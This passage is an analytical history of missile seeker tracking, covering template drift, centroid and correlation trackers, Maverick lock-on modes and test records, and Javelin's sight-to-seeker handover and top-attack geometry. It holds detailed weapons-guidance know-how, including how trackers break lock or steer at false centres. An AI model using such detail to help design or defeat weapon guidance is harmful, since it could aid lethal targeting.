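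If the error is 0.2 pixel per picture, always in the same direction, the patch slides 6 pixels a second at 30 pictures a second. A target 12 pixels wide would be half out of a patch of the same width after one second and completely out after two. If the errors fell randomly to the left and right, they would largely cancel, and the typical displacement after one second would be only about 1.1 pixels. Steady errors therefore do most of the harm. They can arise, for example, when a vehicle keeps moving in one direction past a hedge and the patch includes some of the hedge.

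Drift is hard to detect from the match score. Each picture differs little from the one before, so the latest patch nearly always matches well, even when it has slid off the target. The tracker's measure of confidence can therefore stay high while the lock moves from a vehicle to the ground beside it, and the tracker can lose the target, which is called break-lock, without reporting the loss.

Reischer gives the example of a vehicle that drives behind a large bush. As the vehicle passes out of sight, each refreshed template contains less vehicle and more bush. When the vehicle comes out on the other side, the tracker often stays on the bush, because refreshing has kept the template similar to whatever was in the gate, as the designers intended. A year earlier, Gilbert and Giles had described the same danger in general terms, as a description that adapts until it accepts the wrong object as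 the right one.

In *The Template Update Problem* (2003), Matthews, Ishikawa and Baker of Carnegie Mellon University measured the trade-off on an ordinary 972-frame video of a car. With a template that never changed, the tracker lost the car after frame 312. When they refreshed the template in every frame, the patch drifted off the car sooner, by about frame 200.

Their solution was to refresh the template but also keep the original. The tracker finds the car with the latest patch, then refines that position by comparing the result with the original patch. If the adjustment is large, the tracker treats it as an error and leaves the template unchanged for that picture. With this correction, the tracker followed the car to the end of the video.

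It is unclear how much this correction would help a missile that locks on from far away. The method stretched and rotated the first patch to fit the current view, so that patch needed enough detail for a comparison. Rockwell's seeker might have started with only two pixels, and stretching them would not add the detail needed to show the side of a vehicle.

Designers of current trackers still have to guard against drift. *SDG-Track* (2025), which turns a camera to follow a flying drone, updates its template only after the target's shape has held steady for 50 pictures, so that an object passing in front does not become part of the template. *Moving Like a Human* (2026), a design for tracking people from the air, blends each new picture into its template at a weight of only 2 per cent. It adapts faster only when a separate check finds that the tracked object is moving as a person would.

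### Using several methods at once

Because the methods fail in different conditions, designers began to combine them. Rockwell's seeker ran a correlation tracker, a contrast tracker and a moving-object detector in parallel. The contrast tracker compared the average brightness inside each candidate box with that of the surrounding pixels, taking into account how much each varied. It also re-estimated the target's size in every picture. A controlling processor averaged the positions from all three, giving more weight to those with higher confidence.

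This kind of average can go wrong in the same way as a centroid. If the correlation tracker places the target at column 10 and the contrast tracker places it at column 16 with equal confidence, the average is column 13, where there may be nothing. The processor could reset a tracker whose results suggested that it had lost the target. In the last part of the flight, when the target overflowed the picture and had no visible outline, the processor relied on correlation alone.

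*Forced correlation/mixed mode tracking system* (Hansen, Lepore and Steinman, 1990), a patent assigned to Hughes, describes a tracker that selects centroid or correlation tracking separately for the horizontal and vertical directions. If the target has contrasting background on both sides but not above and below, the tracker uses the centroid to find the target's horizontal position and correlation to find its vertical position. The operator can also start with correlation only.

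Reischer expected trackers that combined methods to break lock much less often, since the methods would rarely all fail at once. But these trackers still used only brightness, movement and position in the picture.

### What the seeker holds

Orton and Yutzi report that at lock-on, the operator gave Rockwell's tracker the approximate left, right, top and bottom of the target on the viewing screen. The tracker calculated a position and a size from these four numbers and took the brightness pattern from the picture. As with Walleye, the weapon received no information about why the operator had chosen the target.

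Other designs store even less information about the target. *Adaptive gate video gray level measurement and tracker* (Bentley and Woolfson, 1975), a Westinghouse patent, describes how to track a target that appears as several separate regions of different brightness. The tracker selects one region to represent the whole target and describes that region by the smallest rectangle that encloses it. It could, for example, track a vehicle by its warm engine cover.

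A classical seeker represents its target by a position, a size and a brightness pattern, usually with an estimate of movement. It does not classify the target as, for example, a tank, truck or house. Reischer wrote that the trackers then in service treated the object "merely as a grouping of illuminated pixels" within a window.

Modern descriptions of tracking can obscure this by using the word "identity". *Video Tracking*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, says that a single-object tracker starts with a box around the target and carries its identity through the following pictures. Identity here means only that the object in this picture is the same one as in the last. The identification that the Army asks of a Javelin gunner is quite different.

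### Cases that strain the claim

Some trackers have settings that suit vehicles better than other objects. For example, a designer might set the tracker to reject any patch too small or too large to be a vehicle. It seems fair to ask whether such a tracker has a category for "vehicle".

A passive camera measures only an object's angular size. An object three metres long at 1,000 metres covers the same number of pixels as one six metres long at 2,000 metres, or a 30-centimetre box at 100 metres. Without the distance, the tracker cannot distinguish them by size. If the launching system supplies the distance, a size limit of, say, three to ten metres would exclude a dog and a warehouse but still admit a tank, an ambulance, a bus and a garden shed.

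If the target were replaced with a different kind of object that had the same size, brightness and movement, the tracker's output would not change, because the object would still fall within the size limits. The designer set those limits with vehicles in mind, but the tracker cannot use them to distinguish a vehicle from anything else of the same size, so "vehicle-sized" describes what the tracker holds better than "vehicle" does.

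Gilbert and Giles rightly count contrast and edge trackers among the simplest applications of pattern recognition, because a threshold sorts pixels into two classes, "target" and "background". "Target" means only that a pixel is bright enough and lies in the gate. They warn that many unrelated objects in view often meet the same criterion.

A camera system for following missiles at the White Sands test range in New Mexico sorted pixels into target, plume and background. It sampled brightness in two strips of a frame around the target, one where background should appear and one where exhaust should appear. Pixels inside the frame that matched neither strip counted as target. If the frame had been around a bird, the system would have labelled the bird's pixels "target" too. The word "plume" was justified because the staff knew they were filming a missile launch.

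The same paper shows how a tracker could gradually come to sort objects into categories. Gilbert and Giles propose identifying an object by a combination of measured properties, such as its size, orientation, brightness and number of corners. Each added measurement narrows the range of objects that would match. No exact number of measurements turns a filter into recognition, but a tracker that only checks whether an object resembles the one in the last picture is far from recognizing it.

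It is harder to say whether a correlation tracker holds a category, because its template may be a picture of a tank that a person could recognize. The tracker uses that patch only to find the same pattern again, and would do the same with a patch of hedge. But if the template came from a library of tank pictures instead of the operator's lock, a high score would mean "this looks like a tank", even though the formula was the same. The answer therefore depends on where the template came from. In a seeker locked before launch, it came from whatever the operator put in the gate.

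According to Reischer, some of the newest trackers in 1979 could acquire targets automatically by looking for brightness or movement. A rule such as "take the brightest moving patch" works equally well on a tank and an ambulance, so a tracker can pick an object without any means of telling what it is. If the software places the gate this way, the missile may follow something that nobody has looked at, whereas an operator who places the gate has at least looked at what is inside it.

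## Maverick's lock-on procedure, test firings and combat record

Maverick put trackers of this kind into service on a large scale. Development began in 1965 because the Bullpup, a missile that pilots steered by radio, had performed badly in South-East Asia, according to *Raytheon (Hughes) AGM-65 Maverick*, an entry in an online directory of American missiles. By the time production ended around 1999, factories had built more than 75,000 Mavericks for American and foreign forces. The U.S. Air Force fires some of its Mavericks at test targets every year and records the picture from the seekers, which sometimes shows exactly why a missile missed.

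### Television, infrared and television again

The A model gave the pilot a small television picture, so the pilot had to fly close to make out the target. Engineers began work in 1975 on the B model, whose optics doubled the resolution. According to the U.S. Air Force, pilots could then identify and lock onto smaller and more distant targets. The field of view narrowed from 5 degrees in the A model to 2.5 in the B, according to F-16.net, an enthusiasts' site. At three kilometres, those angles cover about 260 and 130 metres of ground.

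The D model's infrared camera could lock on from almost twice as far away as the A model's television camera. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Many Battles of Maverick* (1983) reports that the pilot could switch between views 3 and 1.5 degrees wide. The tracker could follow objects hotter or colder than their surroundings.

The G model entered service in 1989 with a similar infrared seeker and a much heavier warhead for buildings and other hard targets. It had extra software for tracking large objects. A new autopilot let the pilot choose a lower flight path, so cloud was less likely to hide the target from the seeker.

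During the 1991 Gulf War, the desert was so hot that warm ground and objects cluttered the D model's infrared picture. The U.S. Air Force therefore decided to return to television for some Mavericks, fitting older missiles with a modern digital camera. These became the H and K models. The new camera sees farther than the old television seeker and copes better with haze and dim light, but pilots can't use it at night. The Air Force says it also helps the missile keep steering at the centre of a very small target.

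| Model | Picture | Warhead | What changed for the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Television | 57 kg | First model, with a small cockpit picture |
| B | Television | 57 kg | Magnified picture |
| D | Infrared | 57 kg | Night use and longer lock-on range |
| G | Infrared | 136 kg | More tracking options for large targets |
| H | Digital television | 57 kg | Clearer picture by day, no night use |
| K | Digital television | 136 kg | Same picture as the H, with the heavier warhead |

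The C, E and L models are laser-guided, and the F is the Navy's infrared version.

### Locking a tank and locking a building

Maverick pilots usually knew roughly what they were looking for before they saw it. Colonel Thomas Ferguson, the programme's director, described the typical attack to Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1983. Before take-off, intelligence staff would tell the pilot of an A-10, a slow and heavily armed attack aircraft, that there were armoured vehicles in an area the pilot already knew. The pilot would fly there and look for them with the missile's camera. If the vehicles were in the kind of formation the pilot expected, Ferguson said, "he can assume that's his target." The pilot therefore relied on the vehicles' location and arrangement as well as their appearance.

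Other equipment on the aircraft could help point the seeker. A review of the infrared missile by the General Accounting Office, or GAO (1983), lists aids such as a sensor that locates radar transmitters. But the pilot still had to find a target in the missile's own picture, lock onto it and launch.

Schafer Corporation's *USAF Weapon System Evaluation Program* (1999), a contractor's analysis of Air Force test firings, describes two tracking modes for the G model, which differ in what happens at the lock. In point track, a form of centroid tracking, the pilot designates a tank and commands the lock. The software then examines every pixel in the picture, places the gates around the tank and computes its centre. A Javelin gunner, by contrast, fits the box around the vehicle by hand.

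The software then recomputes the centre 30 times a second, using only part of the gated area. The width of this part is half the gate's width or ten pixels, whichever is smaller, and the same rule applies to its height.

Pilots used area track, a form of correlation tracking, for buildings. The missile holds the part of the scene that was under the cross hairs at lock-on, so the pilot chooses a point on the wall as well as the building. The software does not look for the building's outline or middle. If the pilot places the cross hairs near the roof, the missile should fly there.

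In both modes the pilot's role ends at launch. The manufacturer later proposed a version called Longhorn, with a data link that would have let it lock on after launch, but never developed it.

### What the infrared tests measured

The Los Angeles Times article *Maverick Makes Perfect Score* (1985) reports critics' claim that rocks heated by the midday sun had easily drawn the D model off target in early tests. Lieutenant General Lawrence Skantze, who was in charge of Air Force research and development, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that hot rocks and cannon fire could fool the analogue tracker of the 1970s, but said that the critics were relying on old results. Engineers had since replaced that tracker with a digital one.

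The missile scored 20 direct hits in 26 test launches between December 1980 and August 1982. The magazine attributes only two of the six failures to guidance. Two others came from bad solder joints, one from an electrical fault and one from a coding error.

These launches provide little evidence of whether pilots could find the right target to lock on to. The Air Force tested that mainly on flights in which the missile stayed attached to the aircraft. Assistant Secretary Alton Keel told Congress that the probability of acquiring a valid target was 60 to 80 per cent. The hit rate of 20 in 26 applies only after a good lock. If the two rates are independent, the chance of both finding a valid target and hitting it would be between 46 and 62 per cent.

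Even the figure for finding targets may be too favourable. GAO points out that pilots trained in the areas where they flew the tests and made as many as 15 passes in one mission. The Air Force replied that pilots would also fly repeatedly over familiar ground in a war. That is a fair answer for the war the Air Force expected in Central Europe, but less so for a sudden deployment elsewhere.

It is also hard to tell from these tests how much better the new tracker held a target. In European trials in 1978, testers recorded a break-lock whenever the gate drifted off the target without any action by the pilot. In the later trials, they excluded losses they attributed to the test itself, such as those caused by software that behaved differently while the missile was still on the aircraft. The exclusion was reasonable, but as GAO notes, it means the two break-lock rates are not comparable.

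### Firings and hit claims in combat

The Air Force received Maverick in August 1972, five months before the Paris ceasefire agreement, so American pilots had little time to use it in Vietnam. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, all users together had launched 100 Mavericks in combat by March 1983, with 87 direct hits and five deliberate near misses meant to disable tanks without destroying them.

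The magazine gives no separate figures for Vietnam and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, but it says that Israel fired most of the 100 missiles, so Vietnam could account for at most 49. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, and the article defends Maverick against critics without saying who assessed the hits. F-16.net adds that conditions in 1973 were ideal, with good visibility over land. The 87 per cent is probably best read as a claim about what the missile could do in clear weather.

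The record from the 1991 war is much larger. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) lists 1,673 B models, 3,405 D models, 177 G models and 41 laser-guided missiles, which add up to 5,296. Its subtotal of 5,255 leaves out the laser-guided missiles, although the cost beside it includes them. PBS Frontline's *Listing of Munitions Employed in Desert Storm* also gives 5,296, with 5,255 fired by the Air Force and 41 by the Marine Corps. The figure of 5,278 launches sometimes given for the war matches neither of GAO's totals.

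A-10s fired most of these Mavericks. *Air Campaign Against the Iraqi Army in the Kuwaiti Theater of Operations* (Frostic, 1994), a RAND study for the Air Force, attributes all 5,255 to A-10s, but this can't be right because it also reports that F-16s fired 124. GAO's estimate of about 4,800 for the A-10s is more plausible.

Frostic had not seen a full count of hits but writes that more than 80 per cent of the missiles reportedly hit the targets pilots had designated. F-16s reportedly scored 115 hits from 124 launches, or 93 per cent. In film of 500 launches by one A-10 squadron, 94 per cent of the missiles had a confirmed lock when they left the aircraft, and about 30 did not.

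Some of these hits may have achieved little. Pilots made most attacks from above 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres), and Frostic writes that at such distances they could mistake trucks for combat vehicles and could not always tell whether a vehicle had already been destroyed. A missile that struck a burnt-out tank would still count as a hit on the designated target. The U.S. Army credited only one-third of the A-10 kills that liaison officers had verified on video.

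The A-10 units' own claims support the same conclusion. They reported destroying 4,218 targets of all kinds with all their weapons. If 80 per cent of about 4,800 Mavericks hit, and each of those 3,840 hits destroyed a separate target, then thousands of bombs and about a million cannon rounds destroyed fewer than 400. Some Mavericks therefore probably hit vehicles that were already wrecks, or did not destroy what they hit.

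American forces used another 918 Mavericks in Iraq in 2003, according to Human Rights Watch's *Weapons Used in the Air War*.

### Gates that grew too slowly

The annual test firings provide evidence that is missing from the combat record. Ground crews take missiles from operational stock and fit them with equipment that transmits the seeker's picture and other data during flight. Surveyors then measure where each missile landed. Frostic gives hit rates of 85 to 87 per cent for five years of these tests, close to what pilots claimed in 1991. Results from 1993 onwards were worse.

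Between 1993 and February 1998, pilots fired 90 G models in point track at targets about the size of a tank. According to Schafer Corporation, 50 hit (56 per cent), 14 flew over the target and 26 missed in other ways. In the same period, 46 of 65 D models hit (71 per cent). With samples of this size, two equally good missiles would show a gap that wide about one time in twenty, so the hit rates alone don't prove that something was wrong with the G model.

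The recordings are more convincing. Schafer Corporation examined a February 1998 firing by an A-10, call sign Hammer 22, at a tank 2,600 metres away. The missile tracked steadily for nearly all of its 7.3-second flight. About 0.17 seconds before it passed over the tank, the picture shows the gates clearly off the tank's real centre. The missile kept steering towards the false centre and hit the ground there.

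The gates could keep up while the target grew slowly in the picture, but they fell behind at the end, when a target grows fastest. At a steady speed, the tank would have grown about sevenfold in the first 6.3 seconds and then almost sixfold in the next 0.83 seconds.

A gate that is too small can give a false centre without appearing to fail. Suppose a tank fills 40 lines of the picture, but the gate is only 20 lines high and covers the tank's upper half. Every line in the gate is equally hot, so the average position lies in the middle of the gate, ten lines above the middle of the tank. The tracker cannot detect this error because the lower half of the tank, which would pull the average down, is outside the gate.

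This fits the recordings, in which the missile signaled no break-lock or other fault while it steered at the wrong place. A missile that loses its target completely may register the loss, but this one still had something in its tracking gates.

In laboratory tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, the G model's gates grew at about one-third the rate of the D model's for the same target. The specifications for both missiles had identical equations for this growth, so the G model did not meet its specification. The contractor changed the software, and the Air Force planned to flight-test the new version in February and May 1999.

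Schafer Corporation also recalculated the hit rate as if all 14 missiles that flew over had hit. The G model's rate would then be 64 out of 90, or 71 per cent, almost exactly the same as the D model's. This supports the idea that slow gates explain the difference. But one of the 14 shouldn't count as a hit, because its pilot had locked it onto a fire, which it would have hit even with perfect gates. Counting it as a miss gives 63 out of 90, or 70 per cent, which doesn't change the conclusion.

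### Errors of the lock and errors of the tracker

The pilot locked the missile on a fire, which was the wrong object, and the tracker then steered at a false centre. A hit rate cannot separate these two errors. Schafer Corporation's accounts of the 1998 firings include lock errors, tracker errors and some cases that are hard to assign to either.

| What happened | Missiles | The lock | The tracking |
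|---|---|---|---|
| Flew over a tank in point track | 2 | Right object | False centre |
| Flew over a ground fire | 1 | Wrong object | False centre |
| Hit the wrong building | 2 | Wrong object | Worked |
| Flew over debris from an earlier hit | 1 | Wrong object | Missed the debris |
| Missed after the pilot misidentified the target | 1 | Wrong object | No fault reported |
| Hit short of a building | 1 | Apparently on the ground in front | No fault reported |
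| Flew over a building in area track | 4 | Right object | Possibly within its specified accuracy |
| Broke lock at or just after launch | 2 | No error reported | Lost the target |
| Followed a fire or hot spot near a tank | 2 | Unclear | Unclear |

The table leaves out missiles that failed because of loose circuit cards or for unexplained reasons.

The two missiles that hit the wrong buildings had been locked onto those buildings by their pilots. The testers scored both as misses, which lowered the hit rate just as seeker failures would have. In combat, pilots who did not realise their mistake might have reported both as hits on the designated target. The recorded hit rate could therefore depend on whether the scorer knew which building the pilot was supposed to attack.

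The missiles that flew over buildings did so partly because the accuracy specification was too loose for targets of that size. In area track, it allowed an error of one thousandth of a radian, or one metre for every kilometre of distance. In June 1998, pilots fired from an average of 8.7 kilometres, where the allowed error was 8.7 metres. The simulated buildings were about 12 metres high, so a missile aimed at the exact middle could pass more than two metres above the roof and still meet the specification.

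Some pilots did not know about this limit and thought area track was better for large targets. They also thought a G model in point track would fly over most targets, whatever their size. In the August firings, all eight G models that hit buildings were in point track, and both fired at buildings in area track missed. The pilots seem to have assumed that a real fault with tank-sized targets also applied to large ones, for which area track was riskier at long range.

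A break-lock can also start outside the tracker. In one August firing, the launcher probably held the missile too long and jerked it as it left. The target jumped across the seeker's picture within a few hundredths of a second, and the software couldn't recapture it because it had moved outside the gate. In the other case, several objects were inside the gates at launch, and the gates then closed in the wrong place. The data were too incomplete to show why.

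The two missiles that followed fires or hot spots are the hardest to classify. Schafer Corporation says that they tracked incorrect targets near the real ones, but does not say whether the pilots had locked on to the hot spots or the trackers had moved to them. Frostic describes both kinds of error in the 1991 war. Locks on tanks behind protective earth banks tended to shift from the tank to the bank, and early in the war pilots sometimes fired at such positions when they were empty.

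The fire in February 1998 is clearer. An A-10 with the call sign Hammer 21 launched the missile from about 1.9 kilometres away. (The launch table and the main account both give that call sign, but a later passage says Hammer 23.) According to Schafer Corporation, the fire gave a stable signature similar to a tank's. This is less surprising in light of a study that GAO quoted in 1983, which found that weather and a tank's recent activity changed its infrared appearance more than the type of vehicle did, so pilots could not learn a single heat pattern for tanks.

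The tracker followed the fire as steadily as it would have followed a tank, until the fire grew larger than the tracking gates and the missile flew over it.

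## Javelin's sight, track gates and handover

Maverick pilots had to find their target in the missile's own picture. A Javelin gunner finds the target through a separate, reusable sight, then hands it over to the missile's seeker. The sight gives the gunner a better picture for identifying targets than the missile could, but the handover makes it possible to identify the right vehicle and then lock the seeker on the wrong one.

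### Why Javelin has two cameras

Lyons, Long and Chait (2006), in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of the Stinger and Javelin Missile*, attribute the difference between the two cameras to their jobs. The gunner needs fine detail to tell a friend from an enemy, so the sight has the sharper picture. The seeker only has to detect a target that the gunner has already recognised and boxed. Cost is another reason to put the better camera in the sight, because every shot destroys a seeker.

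The seeker has a grid of 64 by 64 infrared detectors. Its view is one degree wide, so each detector covers about 55 centimetres at 2,000 metres. A tank facing the gunner, 3.5 metres wide and 2.4 metres high, fills roughly six detectors by four. The original sight had a column of 240 detectors, and a mirror swept the scene across them. If the column spans the two-degree height of the sight's narrow view, each detector covers about 29 centimetres at the same range, and the tank is eight rows high. Both pictures are magnified nine times, so the tank looks equally large in each, but the seeker shows it in about half as many rows.

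GAO's *Javelin Antitank Weapon* (1992) found that the Army's 1988 requirement was only for a sight that could distinguish categories such as trucks and tanks, not friend from foe. The Secretary of Defense had told Congress that Javelin's sensor would help troops identify enemy formations from farther away, but the Army did not plan to assess whether it would. To save money, the Army was considering a less sharp sight that could still tell a tank from a truck. GAO recommended that the Secretary decide whether Javelin needed to identify targets and, if so, write that into the requirement. Under the 2013 training circular, gunners must identify targets, a judgement that the original requirement did not oblige the equipment to support.

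### What changes between the two pictures

Lines in the sight's narrow view mark the area that the seeker will show. At 2,000 metres, the original narrow view covers about 105 by 70 metres and the seeker about 35 by 35, one-sixth of the area. The gunner may have identified a vehicle as the third in a column or the one beside a barn, but the rest of the column or the barn may be out of view after the switch to the seeker.

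The seeker also needs about ten seconds to cool before it produces a picture. A vehicle moving at 36 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in that time, so the gunner has to keep following it in the sight. According to the U.S. Army, the gunner can adjust contrast and brightness in the sight but not in the seeker's picture. A vehicle that these adjustments made easier to see may therefore look fainter when the gunner switches to the seeker.

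The Army accepts the loss of detail because at this stage "the gunner already knows what the target is". This is true only if the object in the seeker's picture is the one the gunner identified in the sight. Suppose an enemy vehicle and an allied vehicle stand 15 metres apart at 2,000 metres. Both fit in the seeker's view, and each is a warm patch of about 25 pixels. The details that distinguished them in the sight may be gone, so the gunner has to remember which was on the left. If the vehicles changed places while the seeker was cooling, the gunner must also have noticed.

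In daylight the Army allows a faster procedure that skips the infrared sight, which takes two and a half minutes or more to cool. The gunner finds the vehicle by eye or in the sight's colour view, which magnifies four times, and switches straight to the seeker. The gunner then has to match a vehicle seen in visible light to its heat image in the seeker, without first having seen it in the sight's sharper infrared picture.

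### What the gunner judges and what the lock confirms

Once the vehicle is in the seeker's view, the gunner sets the height and width of the track gate, which depends on knowing what the object is. For example, the Army wants the gate to enclose the main body of a tank and leave out the gun barrel. Suppose the body covers 12 by 4 pixels and the barrel is a single row of five. A gate around the body holds 48 pixels, all of them target. A gate that also takes in the barrel holds 68, of which 15 are background. The gunner can recognize the thin warm strip as a barrel, which the seeker cannot do, and so knows where to set the gate's edge.

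Other targets need more interpretation. To target a bunker, the gunner boxes its firing port, so the tracker follows that opening rather than the whole bunker. If dust or smoke hides part of a vehicle, the gunner estimates where the hidden edges are and tries to box the whole vehicle.

When the seeker locks, the gates and cross hairs on the display stop flashing and stay lit. This confirms only that the tracker has locked onto something inside the gate, not what type of vehicle it is, whose it is, or whether it is the one the gunner identified through the sight.

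| Question | Who or what settles it | Can the gunner still change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this vehicle hostile, and should we attack it? | Gunner and leaders | Until launch |
| Is this the same vehicle in the seeker's picture? | Gunner | Until launch |
| Where are the target's edges? | Gunner | Until launch, by releasing the lock |
| Can the tracker follow what is in the gate? | Missile electronics | Gunner can reject the lock |
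| Should the missile dive or fly a flatter path? | Gunner; diving is the default | Until lock-on |
| Is the missile fit to launch? | Electronics | No |
| Which point on the vehicle should the missile hit? | Tracker, late in the flight | No |

Before launch, the gunner can also return to the sight for another look. GlobalSecurity's page *FGM-148 Javelin* confirms this but describes locking and launching as a single trigger pull, while the Army's account describes them as separate commands. Separate commands let the gunner decide against firing after the missile has locked on.

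The equipment limits how long the gunner can hesitate. Once the gunner activates the seeker, its battery and cooling gas last about four minutes before someone has to fit a new unit. The display may also warn that the missile is close to overheating, and the Army then wants the gunner to launch as soon as possible. Both limits put pressure on a gunner who is still unsure of the target, though they are unrelated to the target itself.

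### From Tank Breaker to Javelin

Around 1980, American engineers planned to let a computer do the handover. They were developing an infrared seeker for the Hellfire missile, with a 32 by 32 grid of detectors like the Rockwell seeker described earlier. They also had in mind a replacement for the Dragon, the infantry's anti-tank missile at the time. A helicopter's crew would find the target in the aircraft's infrared sight, which would point the missile's seeker roughly at it. A computer would then correct the seeker's aim by matching its picture to the sight's.

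This is correlation again, but between two cameras instead of two moments. The computer takes a patch of the sight's picture around the target, rescales it to the seeker's pixels and looks for the best fit. Suppose that each pixel covers 0.1 thousandths of a radian in the sight and 0.25 in the seeker. A patch 40 pixels wide in the sight has to shrink to

40 × 0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 16 pixels.

If the best fit is then six pixels to the right of the seeker's centre, the seeker is pointing

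6 × 0.25 = 1.5 thousandths of a radian

too far left. The engineers planned to lock on at about five kilometres, where that error comes to 7.5 metres, or roughly the length of a tank. Without the correction, the seeker could be centred on the vehicle next to the target.

A patch that shows only the target vehicle may match a similar vehicle nearby equally well, but if it includes the surrounding road and trees, their arrangement can help to tell the two apart. The cameras may also use different infrared wavelengths, so a surface that is bright in one picture could be dull in the other.

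The operator still selects the target, and the computer only checks whether two image patches show the same thing. The engineers planned a later version in which the missile would take off from behind cover, search an area, rank possible targets with classification software and lock onto one by pre-set rules, so software would have picked the individual vehicle. Javelin's designers left both the choice of target and the handover to the gunner.

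Javelin came out of Tank Breaker, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA's *Tank Breaker/Javelin* dates the programme's start to the 1970s, while Lyons and colleagues date it to 1981, perhaps because DARPA counts earlier preparatory work. The Dragon missile reached only about 1,000 metres, and its gunner had to stay exposed and keep the sight on the target for up to 11 seconds while commands travelled to the missile along a wire. DARPA wanted a missile that could fly 2,000 metres, weighed less than 35 pounds (16 kilograms), struck tanks from above and needed nothing from the gunner after launch. Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments developed infrared seekers for it and tested them on aircraft, but there was not enough money to build complete missiles.

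In 1986 the Army started a competition among three designs, with contracts worth $30 million each. The designs differed in how long the gunner stayed involved. Ford Aerospace proposed a missile that would follow a laser beam from the gunner. Hughes proposed one that would unspool an optical fibre and send its picture back along it. Texas Instruments offered the fire-and-forget seeker from Tank Breaker. Sceptics in the Army dismissed this idea as "You fire, and the missile forgets," according to Big Think.

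Texas Instruments, in partnership with Martin Marietta, won the competition, and full-scale development began in 1989. The Army got a missile whose gunner could take cover or fire again at once, but it gave up the second look at the target that the fibre offered as the missile came closer.

Texas Instruments had made enough of the seeker's 64-by-64 detector grids to win the competition, but only 0.5 to 2 per cent of those it went on to produce met the full standard. Lyons and colleagues write that the problem could have doubled the cost of development and led to the programme's cancellation. A Hughes laboratory in Santa Barbara had a design that was easier to manufacture, and the programme switched to it. The seeker's coarse picture therefore reflected how hard even a 64-by-64 grid was to make, as well as what the missile needed.

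### How a dive changes the target

By default, Javelin attacks from above, where tanks usually have the least protection. When fired at a target 2,000 metres away, it climbs to about 160 metres and then dives. The gunner locks onto the tank's front or side, but the missile arrives facing the roof.

Treat the tank as a box of height H and length L, facing the missile. If the seeker looks down at an angle θ, the tank's apparent height is

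H cos θ + L sin θ,

where the first part is the front of the tank and the second is the roof. For a tank 2.4 metres high and 7 metres long, the picture changes as follows:

| Angle of view | Front | Roof |
|---|---|---|
| Level, at lock-on | 2.4 m | 0 m |
| 18 degrees (160 m up, 500 m away) | 2.3 m | 2.1 m |
| 45 degrees (160 m up, 160 m away) | 1.7 m | 4.9 m |

At 45 degrees, about three-quarters of what the seeker shows was not in the gunner's picture. The heat pattern changes too, as the warm wheels and tracks disappear under the hull and the top of the engine compartment comes into view. One degree covers only 3.5 metres at a distance of 200 metres, so even the front of a tank is too wide to fit in the picture for the last 200 metres, or about 1.4 seconds at the missile's average speed.

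The tracker therefore cannot rely on the picture taken at lock-on. According to Lyons and colleagues, it compares the target's appearance, shape and movement with each new picture and updates its reference. Constant updating brings back the risk of drift. The Carnegie Mellon remedy of checking each result against the original patch would be difficult here, because that patch shows the front of the tank and the missile's later pictures show the roof.

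Before anyone fired a missile with the tracker, engineers refined it by carrying seekers on aircraft and testing the software on the seekers' recordings. In the final phase of flight, the tracker also selects the exact point to hit on the vehicle the gunner chose.

The gunner chooses the flight path. If a tank is under a bridge or a roof, a diving missile may hit the structure instead, so the gunner can select a flatter path that peaks at about 60 metres. The seeker is not designed to recognise that a target is under cover, so the gunner has to notice this.

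### Test results

Lockheed Martin's date of 1994 for the start of Javelin's full-rate production, given earlier, is probably when low-rate production began. According to *FGM-148 Javelin*, a page from the Washington think tank CSIS, a person first fired the missile in March 1993, and the first round of operational testing ended that December. GAO's *Army Acquisition* (1996) put the start of full-rate production in 1997, as does DARPA. By then the Army had redesigned the weapon, and GAO urged it to test the new version operationally before full-rate production.

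The clearest public test results are for the F model, whose warhead throws out more fragments. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported on 22 flights in fiscal years 2016 and 2017. All 22 missiles locked on and launched properly. Eighteen hit vehicles and two hit structures. The other two were aimed at a group of three people in the open, posing as a team planting a bomb. One missed narrowly and the other completely.

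Twenty hits on vehicles and structures without a miss is a good result but a small sample. A missile that hits 86 per cent of the time would still score 20 out of 20 in about one series in 20. In two of the flights, a new front warhead failed to explode despite the hit, and the Army went back to the old one. DOT&E did not report in its summary whether similar or friendly vehicles stood near the targets, so "proper" lock-on in these tests is weak evidence of how often a gunner would pick the wrong vehicle at handover.

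### Iraq and Ukraine

American forces fired more than 1,000 Javelins in the 2003 Iraq war. Lyons and colleagues call the missile successful on the battlefield but give no number of hits. They add that troops liked to use the sight without a missile, as a night-vision device.

The best-known figure from Ukraine appears in The National Interest's *89 Percent Hit Rate* (2024), which reports, citing the Pentagon, that 89.2 per cent of the first 112 missiles fired in 2022 hit their targets, or 100 hits. Army Recognition's *US Javelin anti-tank missile used in Ukraine becomes a nightmare* also gives 100 hits, but from 120 missiles (83 per cent), citing a Twitter post of 18 March 2022. Since the number of hits is the same, both figures may come from one Ukrainian count, with a mistake in one of the missile totals, and so may not be independent evidence.

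Hambling (2024), in *Reassessing ‘Saint Javelin’*, argues that the share of missiles that destroyed something appears far lower than Javelin's reputation suggests. This may be consistent with the Pentagon's figure, since some hits may have destroyed nothing, as with Maverick in 1991. The early count also covers only a small part of the war. 19FortyFive reports that footage of Javelin has since become scarce, which leaves less evidence for checking later claims.

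Even a reliable count of destroyed vehicles would miss some of the missile's effects. In the Daily Express's *‘Cult of Javelin’* (2022), Sam Cranny-Evans, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, said that Ukrainian troops used British-supplied weapons to engage armoured vehicles so that artillery could destroy them or so that the troops could escape. A missile that halts a column for a few minutes may serve either purpose without destroying anything.

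### The sight and missile in 2026

The current sight, known as Block 1, magnifies up to 12 times in infrared instead of nine. The Army is replacing it with a smaller, lighter one that has better cameras. Soldiers and Marines compared the two in early 2022, and DOT&E's *Javelin Antitank Missile System* reports that the new sight let them detect, recognise and identify vehicles faster and from farther away. In tests in Alaska and Arizona in 2023, soldiers with the new sight engaged targets at least as well as those with the old one. However, a software fault shut the system down three times, and DOT&E judged the new sight effective but not yet suitable for service.

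The Army told Breaking Defense (2024) that it had corrected the fault. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still called for soldiers to try the corrected software before the first unit received the sight. The Army expected to start issuing it urgently between January and March 2026.

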